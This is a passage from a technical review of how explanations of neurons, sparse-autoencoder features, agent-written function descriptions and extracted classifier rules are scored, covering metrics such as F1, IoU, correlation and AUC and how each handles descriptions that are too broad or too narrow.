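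Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT represents sentences. It gives similar sentences similar lists of numbers, so the sentences that score highest in any direction tend to resemble each other. The four datasets also occupy different regions of BERT's space, so their highest-scoring sentences differ. The researchers recommend testing an explanation on several datasets. Many tests are still narrower. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues write in *Beyond Top Activations* that crowdsourced evaluations typically cover only the inputs with the highest activations.

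### From neurons to features

In one response to these problems, Huang and colleagues moved from single neurons to groups of neurons with similar explanations, training a simple classifier on each group's activations. With 16 neurons, F1 rose to 0.73, but 16 random neurons reached 0.69, so choosing neurons by their explanations added little.

Many researchers now explain learned features instead. The sparse autoencoder that extracts them learns to rebuild a model's internal activations from a small number of parts. If x is the list of activations at one token, the autoencoder approximates it as:

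x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

Each f is a direction that the autoencoder has learned, called a feature, and each c is that feature's activation, which is zero for most features on most tokens. Cunningham and colleagues trained their autoencoders to minimize the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations. The penalty pushes the autoencoder to use few features at a time, in the hope that each one will respond to a single kind of input.

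Using OpenAI's scoring method, Cunningham and colleagues found that explanations of such features scored higher on average than explanations of neurons. Individual scores varied widely. Explanations of the first five features in one layer scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

Later controls gave results similar to those for BERT. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports on autoencoders for Pythia language models, including versions with untrained weights. The explanation scores did not separate the trained models from the untrained ones. A feature of an untrained network may still respond reliably to certain words, so its explanation can be accurate, but a high score does not show that the model learned the feature.

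A feature's score can also depend heavily on the test examples. When van der Ben and colleagues drew new examples from the same collection of text, the ten features with the best simulation scores overlapped with the previous top ten about as much as chance would predict, or less. Changing the collection also changed the rankings. Some of that change may be legitimate, because a feature for computer code will behave differently on Wikipedia, but the rankings were unstable even between two collections of general web text.

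The autoencoders themselves are hard to judge by an average such as explained variance, a common measure of how well they rebuild activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a few extremely large activations can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. For the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, their autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Only about 0.11% of the variance lay outside it, so this lowered the overall score by less than 0.04 percentage points.

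### Detection scoring

In 2024, OpenAI researchers remarked that the company's 2023 score depends disproportionately on recall. EleutherAI makes the same point about the feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", noting that a simulator can mark "stop" in every context and still get a high correlation. In the earlier four-token example, the explanation "active on the word 'stop'" scored only 0.57 because one of the tokens was the "stop" in "bus stop". In a 640-token test with the same two activating tokens and no other "stop", the explanation would score 0.99.

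This is compatible with the low recall that Huang and colleagues found, because the original test mainly measures recall on the strongest responses. An explanation can cover all of those and still leave out many weaker ones.

In EleutherAI's alternative, detection scoring, a judge model decides whether each passage activates the feature. The judge sees activating passages from different deciles of the feature's activation distribution, from weak to strong, and 20 random passages that do not activate it. Judging whole passages is easier and cheaper than predicting a number for every token, so researchers can use more examples. An explanation that fits only the strongest responses will lose points on the weaker ones.

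But the non-activating passages are still random, so detection scoring rarely catches an explanation that is too broad. Suppose 1% of non-activating passages contain "stop" in some other context, such as "bus stop". There is an 18% chance that at least one of the 20 random passages does. Usually none does, and the judge is wrong about none of them. If one does, the judge is wrong about only one of the 20.

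In a related method, fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked and the judge decides whether they fit the explanation. Chen found a flaw in fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The software had marked an average of 3.6 tokens in non-activating passages but only 1.9 in activating ones. A rule that only compared the number of marks with the number expected in non-activating passages had a balanced accuracy of 0.969. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on the two groups of passages.) The language models that had read the explanations reached only 0.838.

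When Chen rebuilt the tests with matching numbers of marks, the counting rule's score fell to chance, but one of the original judges scored about the same, so the flaw does not mean that the language models were counting marks. Chen recommends that researchers report each score next to the best score possible without reading the explanation, but does not claim that published rankings of features are wrong.

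### Features that don't respond to similar inputs

A description can also fail because the feature responds inconsistently to similar texts. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected 15 text snippets that activated each feature and asked a language model to write ten new texts like them. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. For example, if all the snippets mention watermelons, the new texts will too, and if only three of the ten activate the feature, its sensitivity is 0.3.

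The team studied features from a large autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 2B model. Of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6.1%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (1.7%) had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. The team tested each feature on only ten new texts, so chance could account for many of the 82. If every feature had a true sensitivity of 0.8 and the ten results were independent, about 44 would still score 0.5 or less. But hardly any would score 0.2 or less, so chance is a poor explanation for the 23.

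Another possible explanation is that the new texts were bad imitations. To check this, human annotators compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with snippets that had activated it. They rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the snippets, close to the 83% for texts that did activate the feature. They rated only one of the 62 failed texts "unrelated".

Sensitivity measures the feature rather than the wording of its explanation, because the language model that writes the new texts is never given an explanation. In early trials, adding an automatically written explanation to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some explanations were too general.

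Low sensitivity limits how precise a short explanation can be. If "mentions of watermelons" is the best summary of the examples but the feature responds to only 30% of similar texts, the explanation's precision on those texts will be about 30%. Rewording it will help only if the texts that activate the feature differ from the others in some way that a person or a model can state.

The results may not hold for all features. The team excluded features that were too rare to supply 15 snippets and those that often stopped responding when the surrounding text was cut. Of the 10,000 features they sampled from the Gemma autoencoder, 2,061 remained, and these were probably simpler than average.

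### Feature absorption

Tian and colleagues describe feature absorption as a special case of low sensitivity with a clear cause. It can occur when one feature covers a broad topic, such as mathematics, and another covers part of it, such as algebra. The pressure to use few features can make the broad feature inactive on an algebra text, where one would expect both to be active.

The autoencoder can lower its penalty on total activation by leaving the mathematics feature inactive on algebra texts. Suppose the model's activations have a component m on every mathematical text and an additional component a on algebra texts, where m and a are perpendicular and have length 1. The autoencoder can rebuild an algebra text, m + a, with a mathematics feature and an algebra feature that each have an activation of 1, for a total of 2. It can also learn a single algebra feature that points along m + a,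 which needs an activation of only √2, or about 1.41. The error is the same in both cases, so the penalty favours the single feature.

The explanation "active on mathematical text" is then right about geometry and arithmetic but wrong about all of algebra. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal this, because the feature doesn't activate on algebra, so the activating examples contain none, and random non-activating passages seldom do. Unlike the exceptions of an erratic feature, this one is easy to add to the explanation, which becomes "active on mathematical text, except algebra".

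Cunningham and colleagues found a similar pattern in a feature that was active only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. Two other features responded to apostrophes in contexts such as "I'll" and "don't". Absorption could produce this pattern, but so could an autoencoder that learned a separate feature for each context.

Tian and colleagues also found that larger autoencoders had lower average sensitivity, across seven autoencoder types. Absorption may contribute to this, since a larger autoencoder has room for more specialized features.

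### Harder negative examples

A better test of an over-broad explanation would use non-activating texts that seem to fit it, such as "bus stop" for the "stop" explanation. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) describes work by Ma and colleagues that uses texts similar in meaning to the activating ones. McCann proposes taking the texts from similar features instead.

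The proposal grew out of an analysis of 722 features that human experts had labelled. The labels averaged about three words, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" appeared 101 times. Some of the notes on those features add conditions, such as "algebra contexts" or "scientific contexts", that the label leaves out. Of the 722 features, 70 had notes, and 39 of those notes contained qualifications such as "mostly", "sometimes" or "except". Keeping only the labels loses these exceptions that the experts had noticed.

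To calculate McCann's discrimination score for a feature, a tester first finds the other features that are most often active on the same texts. For each of these neighbours, the tester collects pairs of texts in which one text activates only the original feature and the other activates only the neighbour. A language model reads the explanation and estimates how likely each text is to activate the original feature. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher estimate to the text that activates the original feature. If an explanation such as "plural nouns" fits both features equally well, the score will be about 0.5, the same as guessing.

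McCann has not tested the method on real explanations. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, it would take about 32 times as much computation as a detection score. It may also miss absorption, because it picks neighbours by how often they are active on the same texts as the original feature. If an algebra feature is active where the mathematics feature is inactive, the two will rarely be active together, and the tester may never compare them. Choosing neighbours by the similarity of their explanations might work better in that case.

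## Which standard scores notice that a description is too broad or too narrow?

Huang and colleagues, who found many errors in OpenAI's high-scoring explanations, changed the test inputs and replaced correlation with F1 as the scoring formula. The formula matters even when the inputs stay the same. In a paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 formulas, or metrics, and found that only five reliably give a lower score when a description becomes much too broad or much too narrow. Even those five scores hardly change when a description leaves out a small exception.

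### Putting the metrics into one form

The comparison uses a framework called NeuronEval, which reduces a test to two lists and a metric that turns them into a score. The first list holds the neuron's activation on each test input. The second holds, for each input, a 1 if the description applies and a 0 if it doesn't, or a probability in between. Evaluation methods differ in the metric, in who or what supplies the second list, in whether they score whole inputs or smaller pieces such as tokens, and in the choice of test inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues fitted methods from 19 studies into this framework.

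In NeuronEval's terms, crowdsourced tests that show people only a neuron's top-activating images measure only recall, because they include no images on which the neuron is inactive. Some papers call the same quantity precision, because they treat the neuron as a detector for the concept.

Besides agreement rate, precision, recall, F1, correlation and balanced accuracy, the following metrics matter here:

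- Intersection over union (IoU) takes all inputs that activate the neuron or fit the description, and gives the share that do both. F1 equals 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU), so the two always rank descriptions in the same order.
- AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) compares a random input that activates the neuron with a random one that doesn't. It is the chance that the description gives the first a higher prediction, with ties counting half. For yes-or-no predictions, it equals balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of silent inputs that the description correctly leaves out.
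- AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) suits graded predictions. The tester lowers the threshold for a "yes" step by step and averages the precision at each step, weighted by the recall gained there.
- Cosine similarity follows the formula for correlation but skips the step of subtracting each list's mean.

### The "pets" neuron and the two tests

Suppose a test set has six pictures, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron is active on the three pets. Four possible descriptions score as follows:

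| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" has perfect recall even though it is wrong about half of the pictures, and "dog" and "cat" have perfect precision even though each leaves out some of the pets. Only IoU ranks "pet" above all the other descriptions.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests that work for any neuron with a known best concept. The missing-labels test simulates a description that is too narrow by deleting the label from each input that has the concept with a probability of one half. The extra-labels test simulates a description that is too broad by adding labels to random other inputs until the number of labels has about doubled. A good metric should score the altered labels lower than the original ones.

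The researchers rescaled each metric to run from 0 to 1 and measured the share of neurons on which the score fell by more than 0.001. A metric passed if that share was above 90% in each test, for both real and simulated neurons. The real neurons came from eight settings with vision and language models. The simulated neurons matched their concepts perfectly, and each was active on between one in 10,000 and half of the inputs.

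| Metric | Missing labels, real neurons | Missing labels, ideal neurons | Extra labels, real neurons | Extra labels, ideal neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 24% | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Recall | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 100% | 54% | 60% |
| AUC | 95% | 100% | 59% | 60% |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 88% | 100% | 60% | 44% |
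| Correlation, all inputs | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| AUPRC | 96% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last five metrics in the table pass both tests. Recall fails the extra-labels test completely because covering more inputs can never lower it. Precision fails the missing-labels test because deleting labels at random doesn't change the proportion that are correct, on average. On real neurons, precision fell about half the time.

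The results for real neurons are averages over the eight settings, one of which is very different from the others. For the final layer of a network that recognises places, F1 and IoU fell on only 57% of neurons in the missing-labels test, and AUPRC fell on 84%. In each of the other seven settings, F1 and IoU fell on at least 95%. Correlation fell on at least 97% of neurons in every setting and in both tests, so the evidence for it is stronger.

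### Why rare activity makes metrics fail

If we add 994 pictures of furniture to the six animals, the description "animal" is wrong on three pictures out of 1,000, so its agreement rate rises from 50% to 99.7%. Its balanced accuracy is 0.998, because it covers every pet and correctly leaves out 994 of the 997 other pictures. But its IoU is still 0.5, because IoU excludes pictures that neither activate the neuron nor fit the description.

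Suppose an ideal neuron, whose activity matches its labels exactly, is active on a share γ of inputs. Doubling the number of inputs labelled active creates false positives on another γ of the inputs, which lowers the agreement rate by γ and balanced accuracy by γ/(2(1 − γ)). For a neuron that is active on one input in 10,000, the drops are only 0.0001 and about 0.00005. F1 falls by a third and IoU by a half, however rare the activity is. Correlation falls from 1 to about 0.71 when γ is small.

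Balanced accuracy and AUC are better at detecting missing labels. Recall makes up half of balanced accuracy, so losing half of the labels lowers it by 0.25 for any γ. For rare neurons, both metrics therefore penalise narrow descriptions, but they hardly penalise broad ones.

The results on real neurons fit this account. Two of the eight settings use bird photographs, and every tested concept appears in at least 5% of the images. In those settings, balanced accuracy fell for every neuron in the extra-labels test. In the two settings with GPT-2 models, where many concepts are much rarer, it fell for fewer than 10% of neurons. Learned features are often active on very few inputs, so a metric that fails on rare concepts is poorly suited to them.

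Metrics with opposite weaknesses can be combined, as F1 combines precision and recall. Reverse AUC treats the neuron's activation as the prediction and the concept label as the truth. It fails the missing-labels test, but the harmonic mean of AUC and reverse AUC passes both tests on ideal neurons.

### Why top-and-random sampling turns a pass into a fail

Correlation passes when the tester uses all inputs but fails with top-and-random sampling, for which Oikarinen and colleagues drew 25 inputs from the 0.2% with the highest activations and 25 at random.

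Suppose an ideal neuron is active on 1% of inputs and the extra-labels test adds false labels to another 1%. The 25 top inputs all activate the neuron, so none can have a false label. The chance that at least one of the 25 random inputs has one is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%, and the score fell in 22.6% of the simulation runs. At a frequency of 0.1%, the formula gives 2.5% and the simulation gave 2.7%. Missing labels are much easier to catch, because about half of the 25 top inputs lose their labels.

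Testers can correct for the biased sampling by weighting the inputs. An input that is 100 times as likely to be drawn as it would be in a uniform sample gets a hundredth of the weight. The follow-up paper *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an early version of *Beyond Top Activations*, used this correction to estimate correlation over all 50,000 images of a standard test set. Paying three people to label every image would have cost about $600 per explanation. Weighted sampling and a statistical model of the raters' mistakes reduced that to $0.72.

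The raters' mistakes had to be modelled because raters were wrong about 13% of the time. For a concept that appears in one image out of 1,000, that error rate would produce about 130 false labels for each true one.

The team tested five methods of explaining neurons on 200 neurons from two image models. The best method had an average correlation of only 0.19, and two methods based on large language models had about 0.12. The researchers partly blame the focus on the strongest activations, which makes explanations too specific to cover weaker ones. The best method was the only one designed to fit the whole range of activations.

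### Neurons with known concepts

A metric could pass both tests and still be bad at picking out the right description. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison on neurons whose function is known, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one class. They scored every neuron with every concept on a list and checked whether the correct pairs scored highest. They summarised the result as the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). A value of 1 means that every correct pair outranked every incorrect pair, and guessing gives a value near 0.

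Averaged over ten settings, correlation scored 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, and F1 and IoU both 0.81. Precision scored 0.80, although it fails the missing-labels test. The agreement rate scored 0.72, recall 0.67, and top-and-random correlation 0.66.

The results depend heavily on which incorrect concepts are on the list. In one setting, where the list contained the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet image collection, all three metrics looked almost perfect, with recall and top-and-random correlation at 0.999 and ordinary correlation at 1.00. When the researchers added neurons and concepts for 400 broader categories, each containing several classes, recall dropped to 0.08, top-and-random correlation to 0.44, and ordinary correlation only to 0.94. Recall dropped so far because a category that contains the right class has perfect recall, just as the class itself does.

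Cosine similarity has a weakness that neither of the two label tests reveals. When the researchers added 1 to every activation of a set of neurons trained to detect features of birds, cosine similarity's result in this comparison fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the other metrics' results stayed the same. A constant shift doesn't change what a neuron does, because the next layer can cancel it. The researchers therefore recommend correlation instead. They also caution that neurons in the last layer may differ from those in the middle of a network, which people more often want to explain.

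### How later studies chose and compared metrics

Some later researchers have adopted the tests. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) proposes a method for reading concepts from a model's neurons and lists nine checks to run before using it on a new model. The method must pass two of them, one of which is a version of the corruption check. The other seven describe the limits within which a researcher can use the readings.

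Metrics that fail the tests also remain in use, often alongside better ones. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) evaluates labels for neurons in image models with three scores: the neuron's average activation on generated images that fit the label, an AUC that compares those images with random ones, and a correlation. The label "dog" would do well on the first two for a neuron that responds to all pets, because neither score penalises a label for leaving out cats. The paper points out that average activation does not assess specificity, since a neuron may respond to many other things.

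Van der Ben and colleagues compared the stability of four scoring methods and found that detection scoring was the most stable overall. When they changed the language model that wrote the explanations, lasting differences between features accounted for 75% to 85% of the variation in detection scores, compared with 44% to 57% for simulation scores. But their detection score is an AUC calculated on top-activating and random passages. Both the use of AUC and the selection of passages make it hard to catch a description that is too broad, and a score can be stable because it consistently misses the same errors.

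A score also depends on more than its formula. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), the F1 scores from detection and fuzzing had a correlation of 0.71 across 56 features, so differences in one accounted for only about half of the variation in the other.

### What a pass leaves open

Oikarinen and colleagues call passing their tests a "necessary (not sufficient) condition for a reliable evaluation metric". The tests make very large changes to the labels, while a real exception may affect only a few inputs. The researchers also tried smaller changes on one image model, deleting a quarter of the labels or adding a third, and the same five metrics passed. They got similar results when they replaced the random changes with real categories, using a concept's largest subcategory or the smallest category that contains it, but these changes are also much larger than many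 exceptions.

Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 of 100,000 inputs. A description covers 980 of these and nothing else. The 20 it misses are all the legal contracts in the test set that activate the neuron. Precision is 100% and recall is 98%, which gives:

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.98/(1 + 0.98) = 0.99

IoU = 980/1,000 = 0.98

For correlation, let m be the share of the neuron's activity that the description misses. If both lists contain only ones and zeros, and the description never applies where the neuron is silent, then:

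correlation = √[(1 − m)(1 − γ)/(1 − (1 − m)γ)]

When γ is small, the correlation is close to √(1 − m). Here m is 0.02 and γ is 0.01, so the correlation is 0.99. Cosine similarity is also 0.99, and AUPRC is 0.98.

The agreement rate is 99.98%, so all five metrics improve on it. But like explained variance, they still average over the inputs the neuron responds to. The drops of 0.01 to 0.02 would be large enough to count as a fall in the sanity tests, which compare a metric's score with its score for a perfect description. Someone who sees a score of 0.99 has no such score to compare it with.

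F1, IoU and correlation would be the same if the 20 missed inputs were scattered at random instead of all being contracts, because these scores depend only on how many inputs fall into each combination of active or silent and covered or not covered.

Measuring such small differences can take a lot of data. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, bound how far a score measured on a sample can be from its true value. For recall, only inputs that activate the neuron count towards the sample size. In the worst case, their bound requires about 4,600 such inputs to guarantee an error below 2 percentage points with 95% confidence, which would take about 460,000 random inputs for this neuron. If the true recall is 98%, however, 1,000 active inputs are enough to bring the standard error down to 0.44 percentage points.

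The agreement rate needed the least data in the simulations, but one example shows that it can be high even when a description is much too narrow. A neuron is active on 5% of inputs, and the concept that is supposed to explain it appears in 0.1%. The two agree on 95.1% of inputs, although the concept covers only 1.8% of the neuron's activity and the F1 score is 0.035.

Efficient sampling can also miss exceptions. The crowdsourcing study chose images mainly by how much each was expected to contribute to the correlation. For the neuron in the contracts example, even with perfect advance estimates of where the description applies, this rule would draw each active input that the description covers about 100 times as often as each one it misses. A sample of 90 inputs, the number used in the study, would have only about a 2% chance of including any of the missed contracts. The estimated correlation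 could still be accurate, because the weights correct for the sampling. If the 90 inputs were instead drawn at random from those that activate the neuron, they would include 1.8 of the missed contracts on average.

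## Do descriptions of whole functions and rule summaries leave out the exceptions?

With FIND, researchers can check which exceptions a description omits, because Schwettmann and colleagues wrote the functions themselves and deliberately altered some of them for some of their inputs. Researchers can't check this directly for a real neuron, because nobody has a complete, correct description of one. In the 2023 FIND experiments, language models often described a function's general behaviour correctly but missed local details. The models missed almost all the alterations to lookup functions such as "returns the capital", and their descriptions still scored well.

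### How FIND works

The benchmark has 2,275 functions. Of these, 1,000 turn one number into another, 1,000 change text (by reversing it, for example), and 275 use a language model called Vicuna to apply a rule to a word. Most of the Vicuna functions measure how closely a word is related to a concept, such as road transport. The other 75 are lookup functions, made up of 25 plain rules and two altered versions of each that return "undefined" for some inputs. For capitals, the exception is Asia in one version and South America in the other.

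The main method Schwettmann and colleagues tested is an agent, a language model that runs the function on inputs it chooses, studies the outputs, tries more inputs and then writes a description. For functions on numbers and text, it also writes a program meant to behave like the function.

The instructions for lookup functions asked directly whether the usual rule failed on any part of the domain. Those for numeric functions also asked about unusual intervals, but described the goal as "a good simple description of f(x) that explains most of the function behavior". An agent could reasonably take that wording as permission to leave out a small exception.

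These are the results for agents that chose all of their own inputs:

| Functions | Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2-70b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Program, squared error | 33% | 12% | 1% |
| Text | Program, exact match | 23% | 13% | 1% |
| Text | Description, multiple choice | 82% | 66% | 33% |
| Concepts | Description, multiple choice | 56% | 39% | 34% |
| Lookups | Description, multiple choice | 78% | 37% | 47% |

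Guessing gives about 33% on the multiple-choice tests. By the researchers' count, even the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

Agents sometimes failed because they searched too narrowly. They tended to start with simple words such as "apple" and "dog", so they learned little about a function that responds to arachnids. When the researchers supplied ten starting words, two of them related to the concept, GPT-4's score on concepts rose from 56% to 89%.

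The two rows for text functions show that GPT-4's score depended heavily on the test. It scored 23% when its programs had to produce exactly the right text, and 82% on a multiple-choice test where an evaluator only had to match its descriptions to examples. Writing a correct program is harder than writing a correct sentence, but Schwettmann and colleagues also note that vague or slightly wrong descriptions can pass the multiple-choice test more easily.

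### Why missing exceptions did not lower the scores

In the multiple-choice test, an evaluator model reads the description and three input-output pairs, such as Germany/Berlin, Germany/Europe and ruby/red. One pair comes from the described function and the other two from different functions. The evaluator picks the pair that fits the description, and repeats this ten times per function. For an altered lookup function, two of the ten correct pairs come from the altered region, such as Peru/"undefined".

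FIND's test includes more South American countries than a random test usually would. A random draw of ten countries would contain none about 52% of the time. But the description "returns the capital", which leaves out the South American exception, can still get eight out of ten in FIND's test.

It may do even better, because the evaluator only has to find the best match of the three. If the alternatives to Peru and "undefined" are a gemstone with its colour and an opera with its composer, the evaluator can choose Peru because it is the only country. Even random guesses on those two questions would raise the expected score to about 8.7.

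Schwettmann and colleagues report that the agents missed the alteration in almost all cases and described the altered functions much as they described the plain versions. Descriptions of the altered functions still scored slightly higher, and the researchers suspect this is because the test is forgiving. With only 25 plain and 50 altered functions, the small difference could also be chance, but the omissions did not visibly lower the scores.

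The researchers also had GPT-4 compare each description directly with the correct one. It rated "maps countries to capitals" as highly similar to the same sentence with "except in South America" added. To test whether an agent can find exceptions, they suggest drawing more of the test pairs from the altered region. If five of the ten pairs came from there, the description "returns the capital" would guarantee only five correct answers.

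They think the agents missed the alterations because they tried too few inputs. This is plausible for South America, but less so for some of the other functions. For example, one returns "undefined" for every head of state who is a man, and an agent would meet such cases almost immediately. Alternatively, Vicuna may sometimes have returned the ordinary answer where the exception applied. Its 91.2% accuracy on lookup functions is an average, so it doesn't show how reliable Vicuna was inside the altered regions.

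### Numeric functions

For numeric functions, the score compares the outputs g(x) of the agent's program with the true outputs f(x) on inputs from −128 to 128:

normalised squared error = average of (f(x) − g(x))² / average of f(x)²

A program succeeds if its error is below 0.1. In about 15% of the basic numeric functions, FIND replaces the outputs in one region with values very close to the function's mean.

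Whether a program can ignore such a region and still succeed depends on where the region lies. Take f(x) = x, whose mean is 0, and suppose that the function returns 0 on an interval of length 20, or 7.8% of the domain. The program g(x) = x ignores the exception, so its squared error is x² inside the interval and 0 elsewhere. Replacing the averages with integrals, which leaves the ratio unchanged, gives:

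- For the interval from 0 to 20, the total error is 20³/3, or 2,667. The integral of f(x)² over the whole domain is 1,395,435, so the normalised error is about 0.002 and the program passes.
- For the interval from 80 to 100, the total error is (100³ − 80³)/3, or 162,667. The integral of f(x)² is 1,235,435, so the normalised error is about 0.13 and the program fails.

These figures were calculated from FIND's published definitions and are not results from the experiments. The two exceptions are equally long and equally easy to describe, but the error for the second is 69 times as large.

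Some of FIND's functions are altered on a finite interval, which is between 5 and 20 long and starts between −100 and 100. For f(x) = x, a program that ignores the altered interval always passes if the interval is shorter than about 11. If the interval is 20 long, the program passes for about four fifths of the possible starting points. Other alterations continue to the end of the domain, and a program that ignores one of those always fails for f(x) = x. The agents also had to give the endpoints of any unusual interval, but the success rate depends only on the program.

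A program can also pass when it is wrong about a part of the domain that the agent has already tested. In one published example, the function returns about 9.7 for low inputs and about 0.7 for high ones, with a steep drop between 4 and 8. GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50, including those in the drop. Its program has both levels right but puts the drop between −6 and 0. At an input of 3, the function returns 9.7 and the program returns 0.7. The normalised squared error, calculated from the published formula and code, is 0.04, well within the limit.

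### Newer agents

Later studies have tested stronger agents on similar problems. Their tasks differ from FIND's, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the studies show which kinds of mistake persist.

*Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (Geng, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on three kinds of hidden system: short programs, rules for generating strings of symbols, and equations. When GPT-4o saw only randomly chosen examples, it stopped improving after about ten. It did better when it could choose further inputs, partly because it could test edge cases. It did worse when it was given the same inputs and outputs without having chosen them, so the benefit did not come from the data alone.

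Experts then examined 20 of the worst failures on each kind of system, all from the runs without chosen inputs. They attributed 16 of the 20 failures on equations and 11 of the 20 on string rules to "overlooking", which means neglecting observations or drawing conclusions that are too general. On programs, the usual fault was instead an unnecessarily complicated hypothesis. For programs and string rules, a language model graded each description against the correct one on a scale from 0 to 10. Schwettmann and colleagues had found that a missing exception hardly affects the scores from this kind of grading.

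Agents from 2026 can find many more rules. *ExplorationBench* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) includes a small programming language with 31 hidden rules, many of which contradict its manual. For example, one command counts list positions from one, although the manual describes it as counting from zero. Each agent could run up to 48 tests, then stated what it had concluded the rules were and solved 70 new problems. In its best run, each of the ten agents stated between 22 and 28 rules correctly. Claude Opus 5 scored highest on the problems, at 89.0%, and stated 27 rules correctly.

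The score on the problems is a poor guide to which rules are missing. Two rules about positions in lists come up in 51 of the 70 problems, so an agent that gets them wrong will usually do badly. A rule that comes up in only one problem can lower an agent's score by at most 1.4 percentage points. Agents also solved only 73.4% of the problems for which they had stated every necessary rule correctly, and they solved 34.6% of those that needed a rule they had stated incorrectly. A problem score therefore cannot replace a check of the stated rules. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which tests how agents learn unfamiliar games, similarly warns that a high score does not establish that an agent has found every hidden rule.

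*Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) checked 54 facts that agents built on four language models had recorded about the hidden workflows of a simulated environment. Compared with the true workflows, 49 facts were completely correct and none were completely wrong. The other five had the right mechanism but missed some of the conditions under which it applies, an error of scope like the missing South American clause. The audit covers only facts that the agents recorded, so it does not show how many they never noticed.

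*More Rules, Longer Lists?* (2026) proposes a way to measure such errors of scope. An agent has to write a program that adds up values but leaves out those in certain hidden classes. The tester adds one value at a time to an example and checks whether the program treats it correctly. If the program includes class members that the agent has not seen before, its rule is too narrow. If it leaves out values that do not belong to the class, its rule is too broad. Each value gets its own test, so a rare value counts as much as a common one.

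### Rules fitted to a classifier

To summarise a classifier, a researcher can run it on a set of cases, record its decisions, and fit a short rule list or a small decision tree to them. Both *CORTEX* (2025) and *RCProb* (2026) define the fidelity of such rules as how often they agree with the original model.

The agreement rate can be high if the rules miss an entire class. Suppose a model approves 900 of 1,000 loan applications, refuses 90 and refers 10 to a specialist. A rule list that approves those 10 and otherwise matches the model has an agreement rate of 99%, even though it never refers anyone. Its macro-F1 score, which averages the F1 scores of the classes with equal weight, is only 0.66. *RCProb* uses macro-F1 to measure how well the rules classify, but not to measure their fidelity.

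Macro-F1 helps here because the exception has its own class. Suppose instead that the model refuses those 10 applications, for a total of 100 refusals, and the rule list still approves the 10. The agreement rate is still 99%, but macro-F1 is 0.97.

Training can give rare classes more weight even when the score does not. For comparison, *CORTEX* trains a decision tree with each class weighted in inverse proportion to its size. This encourages the tree to cover rare classes, but the fidelity score still counts every case once. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) reports precision, recall and F1 along with the agreement rate.

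There is little direct evidence on how often rule lists fail on rare classes. *DeforestVis* (2023) cautions that overall agreement may be a poor measure when classes are unbalanced or some mistakes are more serious than others, but does not measure the effect. *Genos* (2024) extracted rules from models that detect attacks on computer networks, and some of the agreement rates exceeded 0.999. Because the data were unbalanced, it also tested each type of attack separately, and the rules detected all of them. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found that fidelity can also differ between groups of people, even with balanced training data.

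A tester can also check each rule on its own. *RCProb* gives every rule a stated probability of being right and compares it with the rule's precision on new cases. For example, a rule with a stated probability of 99.9% might apply to 20 out of 1,000 test cases and be right about 15 of them. Its precision would be 75%, far below the stated probability, but its five errors would lower the overall agreement rate by only half a percentage point.

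*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) points out that rules can agree with a model on every test case without working the same way. If everyone with a high income in the test data lives in the same district, a rule about the district will match a model that uses income, but it will fail on high earners who live elsewhere.

### Precision and coverage in Anchors

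Some methods explain one decision at a time rather than summarising a whole classifier. Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018, searches for an if-then rule that fits the case and nearly always leads to the same decision. It reports the rule's precision (the share of cases meeting its conditions that get the same decision) and its coverage (the share of all cases that meet those conditions).

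Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) give an example that suits both measures. A model approves a loan for an applicant who earns at least 65,000 and whose debts are at most 30% of income, and it also approves 98% of other applicants who meet both conditions. Suppose 150 out of 1,000 applicants meet them and the model approves 147 of those, out of 600 approvals in total. The rule's precision is 98% and its coverage is 15%. Its recall is 147/600, or 24.5%, because recall counts only approved applicants.

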